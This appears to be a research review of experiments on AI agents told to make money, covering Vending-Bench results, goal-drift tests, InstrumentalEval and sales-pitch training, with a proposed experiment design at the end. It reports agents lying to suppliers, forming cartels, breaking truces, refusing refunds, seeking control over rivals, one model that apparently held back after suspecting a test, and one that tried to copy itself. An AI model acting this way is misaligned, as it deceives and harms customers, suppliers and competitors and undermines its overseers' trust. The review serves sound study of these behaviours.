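Many of the results on agents told to make money come from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models. Its series of tests began with Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), which tested whether models could do a simple job over a long period. The models often got worse at the job as the run went on. Backlund and Petersson noted that the job involves acquiring capital and managing resources, abilities that could also have harmful uses.

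In the current version, Vending-Bench 2, the agent starts with $500, an email account, a storage room and one vending machine in San Francisco. It finds and bargains with wholesalers, stocks the machine and pays a daily fee of $2. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and unhappy customers may demand refunds. The prompt mentions profit, but the score is only the bank balance at the end of the simulated year. In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email one another, but each has its own score.

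Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives these average balances for single-agent runs, along with notes on conduct.

| Model | Closing balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games |
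| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected collusion |

The best of these agents multiplied its money by 31 without lying, so a high balance didn't require deception. Andon Labs asked the agents for a large balance, so having one isn't evidence of hoarding. The balances also don't show how much stock an agent bought along the way.

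One later result suggests that an agent can score badly by acquiring too little. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked twelfth on a vending-machine benchmark, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report. The model suspected that it was being tested and remembered from the benchmark's paper that each product had a reference price and a base level of sales. Its orders were too small to get wholesale prices, and it bargained weakly. The ranking alone can't show whether it held back because it suspected a test or because it misjudged its orders.

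### False quotes and control over rivals

Models often recall prices incorrectly, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text available to the model at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows it made up the number on purpose.

By this standard, Opus 5.5 lied in a run where it was paying $1.35 for a soda. After its supplier refused to lower the price to $1.00, Opus 5.5 told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and that supplier matched the price. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous distributor's prices.

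A lower supplier price raises an agent's closing balance but, as with the coffee firm, raises its revenue only if the agent is short of cash. These runs don't show whether an agent rewarded on revenue would lie less, because Andon Labs scored every agent by the same measure.

Some agents also tried to gain control over their rivals. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. In its reasoning, the model described a relationship "where I control the supply chain". This is closer to power-seeking than a false quote is, since the agent sought influence it could use again. Fable 5 also formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other Andon Labs business simulations.

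Earlier Claude models had behaved similarly. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview created cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Opus 4.8 dropped these practices except for price-fixing, which it did less often. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in every arena game it played, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time.

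Every model was scored on its closing balance, so the scoring can't explain these differences between them. Joining a cartel may raise the balance, but whether a model does so also depends on what its developer trained it to do and how well it spots the opportunity.

### Truces, threats and an absent manager

*Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes a game in which Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and a model called Kimi K3 all bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. The cut reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's margin from 65 cents to 64 cents a bottle and won it customers from its rivals. When Opus 5 matched the lower price, GPT-5.6 Sol asked management to penalize or disqualify Opus 5.

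TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. Opus 5 paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six arena games. It once recognized that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, a US competition law, but later moved towards similar schemes.

The arena's results are hard to apply to an ordinary profit target because management never intervened. It answered every message by saying that it had received the report and might or might not act on it, so an agent could learn during a game that breaking the rules had no consequences. At a real firm, a court or an owner might respond.

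The other feature is a threat to shut down underperforming agents, which appears in an arena prompt quoted in *Andon Labs*, a web page about the company's role in Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview. If an agent's survival depends on outperforming its rivals, it can gain by reducing their profits even when its own don't rise. An agent might undercut a rival to make money, to avoid shutdown, or because the prompt reads like an invitation to play ruthlessly. Rivalry can't explain all the deception, though, because Opus 5.5 also sent false price lists when it ran a machine alone.

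The September results also come from only six single-agent runs per model and four arena games. They show that current models sometimes choose deception or collusion when told to make money, but they don't give reliable rates for other businesses.

### Losing real money

Selling to real customers has been harder. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI agents invent businesses and compete to make the most profit. All 15 businesses on its page were losing money. Together they had lost $2,742 and made 12 sales.

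The ranking of the businesses already depends on the metric. A business called Santa Picked Up had made 4 sales while Exhibit Volume had made none, but Santa Picked Up had lost $177 and Exhibit Volume only $18. All 15 businesses had lost money so far, so an agent that had spent nothing would have ranked first on profit.

A new business usually has to spend money before it earns any, so these early losses could be investments or mistakes. They don't show that the agents were acquiring resources for their own sake.

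### When making money stops being useful

An instrumental goal should lose its importance once it no longer serves the final goal. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, by Arike, Donoway and colleagues, tested whether agents told to make profits temporarily would stop when they should. The study, presented at a 2025 AI ethics conference, used four models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

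Each agent managed a simulated investment fund. Its final goal was to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies the fund invested in, but it was instructed to maximize profit first, as a step towards that goal. In one example, the profit phase ended when the fund's assets passed $5 billion. The agent then had to notice this, sell its high-emission stocks and buy low-emission ones. The profit phase lasted between 2 and 64 simulated quarters, and the agent had 10 more quarters to switch to its final goal.

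Arike and colleagues scored two kinds of failure. An agent drifted through action if it put less of its available money into low-emission stocks than it did in runs with no profit phase. It drifted through inaction if it kept more of its portfolio in profitable, high-emission stocks than it held at the end of those runs. For example, if an agent ends up with none of these stocks without a profit phase but still has 72% of its portfolio in them after one, it scores 0.72 for inaction.

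Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through action in 240 runs, but it scored 0.72 for drift through inaction in the hardest case, which combined the longest profit phase with emails and news articles that favoured profit. The other three models drifted substantially, and more so after longer profit phases. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters, even without the emails and articles. Models generally drifted more through inaction than through action. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, bought almost only the right stocks after the profit phase but failed to sell many of the old ones.

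Further tests point to a simpler cause for this drift than the agent coming to value money for its own sake. When Arike and colleagues deleted the record of the profit phase but left the portfolio as it was, drift no longer increased with the length of that phase, so the holdings themselves didn't explain the trend. When they replaced the record with a single word fragment repeated to the same length, most of the scores fell substantially, so length alone didn't explain it either.

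Arike and colleagues also replaced the agent's earlier actions with random text and kept the messages it had received. Drift then rose with the number of these meaningless examples, which suggests that the models were copying the pattern of their own past behaviour. They call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations with the original results weren't statistically significant.

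In another experiment, some agents had to maximize profit but were given emails and articles urging them to care about emissions, while others had an emissions goal and were urged to care about profit. When the prompt only stated the goal, drift through action ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. Agents told to maximize profit were therefore more easily persuaded away from their goal. This counts against a general tendency to favor money in these models, though the messages in the two versions may not have been equally persuasive. Telling the agent to pursue only its assigned goal greatly reduced drift for both goals.

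The four models in the study are all about two years old, so it is a poor guide to how much current models drift. Arike and colleagues advise against using the test to compare later models, because it was already too easy for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Self-copying for money

He et al. (2025) looked for instrumental goals more directly, with a benchmark called InstrumentalEval. They compared models trained directly with reinforcement learning, such as OpenAI's o1, with models trained on people's ratings of their answers. They expected the first group to adopt more instrumental goals that nobody had asked for. In one early case, a model given the task of making money tried to copy itself.

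Self-copying fits the theory of instrumental convergence, since more copies could earn more money. But o1 differs from older models in both ability and training, so a difference between the groups may not come from the type of reward. Also, the money in this case was part of a written task, not the reward used to train the model.

### Models trained on what buyers choose

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on commercial feedback. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news events. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, read two versions of each text and chose between them.

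The simpler training method, rejection fine-tuning, kept the text that most of the audience preferred and trained the model to produce texts like it. The other method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict what the audience thought of both versions. El and Zou then compared each trained model with its original on new products, candidates and stories, using GPT-4o to check the texts for false or harmful content.

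The gain in the table is the trained model's share of choices minus 50%, in percentage points. The last two columns give the share of texts with misrepresentation (sales) or disinformation (social media).

| Task | Model | Method | Gain | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 0.08 | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Sales | Qwen | Text feedback | 0.52 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
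| Sales | Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 6.26 | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Sales | Llama | Text feedback | 5.93 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Social media | Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 5.44 | 1.66% | 3.97% |
| Social media | Qwen | Text feedback | 7.51 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 2.82 | 7.78% | 6.64% |
| Social media | Llama | Text feedback | 2.43 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Misrepresentation rose in all four sales runs, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One model trained with text feedback described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. In the election task, disinformation rose for both models, and Llama's rate went from 5.08% to 6.41% under either method. But Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate, so training on engagement doesn't always increase disinformation.

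The 6.3% increase in sales and the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing that the abstract reports together come from different runs. Rejection fine-tuning raised Llama's sales by 6.26 points and misrepresentation by 5.7%. The 14.0% rise came with text feedback, which increased sales by 5.93 points. Nobody bought anything in these runs, and "sales" means winning a choice between two pitches.

That 14.0% rise is small in absolute terms, from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches. Even if every additional misleading pitch had turned a certain loss into a certain win, they would explain only about 0.3 of the 5.93 points. If GPT-4o caught most of the misleading pitches, Llama must have become more persuasive mainly in other ways. Real people also preferred its new pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by more than half under rejection fine-tuning, but its sales barely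 increased.

El and Zou measured deception. Their models only wrote text and had no budget to spend or stock to buy, so the experiment couldn't show whether training on sales makes an agent seek more resources. It does show that training a model on what an audience chooses can make it less truthful, even when no one directly rewards falsehood.

### An experiment that changes only the metric

None of these experiments tests whether the same agent acquires more when its goal is revenue than when its goal is profit or user counts. Andon Labs compared models under one score. El and Zou changed the metric and the task together. Arike and colleagues swapped two goals in one simulation, but they measured which stocks an agent held, not how much it acquired.

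Researchers could fill this gap with a simulated vending business in which the agent can rent any number of machines, hire people to restock them and buy advertising. They would keep the model, customers and suppliers the same and change only the sentence that defines the score. The score would be the year's sales after refunds in one version, the year's profit in another, and the number of different people who bought something in the last month in a third.

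They would report inputs and wealth separately. Inputs would include units of stock, days of machine rental, hours of labour and advertising spending. Wealth would be cash plus the resale value of everything the agent owned, minus its debts. A single total would not show that an agent had rented a hundred machines and ended the year with no money.

Because the researchers write the rules for customer demand, they can also calculate the best plan for each score. Suppose profit is highest when an agent buys 400 bottles a month, and revenue is highest when it buys 600. If the profit agent buys 450 and the revenue agent buys 650, the metric accounts for the difference of 200, and each agent buys 50 more than is best for its score. That excess might come from a general tendency to acquire or from poor forecasting. If both agents buy 500, changing the metric made no difference to how much they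 bought.

Some changes to the business would help to separate these explanations.

| Change | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Stock is free, normally priced or twice as expensive | Whether the gap between the profit and revenue agents grows with the price |
| The run lasts a month, a year or an unpredictable time | Whether the agent buys machines only when they have time to pay for themselves |
| The owner withdraws half the cash | Whether the agent resists losing money that its score doesn't count |
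| Management enforces its rules | Whether deception and collusion depend on an absent manager |

The same design could test whether agents' willingness to form cartels depends on the metric they are rewarded on. A price floor can raise profit while reducing revenue, so an agent rewarded on revenue may have less reason to agree to one. The simulation would need to be unpublished, because a model that has read about it might change its behaviour, as Fable 5.2 may have done. The prompt should also leave out any threat of shutdown, or include the same threat for every metric.

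Six runs per metric probably wouldn't be enough. If closing wealth has a standard deviation of $2,000 between runs, an 80% chance of detecting a $1,000 difference at the 5% significance level requires about 63 runs per metric. A year of Vending-Bench with GPT-6 Sol costs $104, so testing three metrics would cost about $20,000 for one combination of price and horizon.

These runs would test agents told to pursue a metric. To test the effect of training, researchers could take three copies of one model and reward each on a different metric, with a limit of five machines. They would then raise the limit to 50 and see whether each copy rents the number that is best for its metric or as many as it can, like the agent that ordered all the coffee its supplier allowed.
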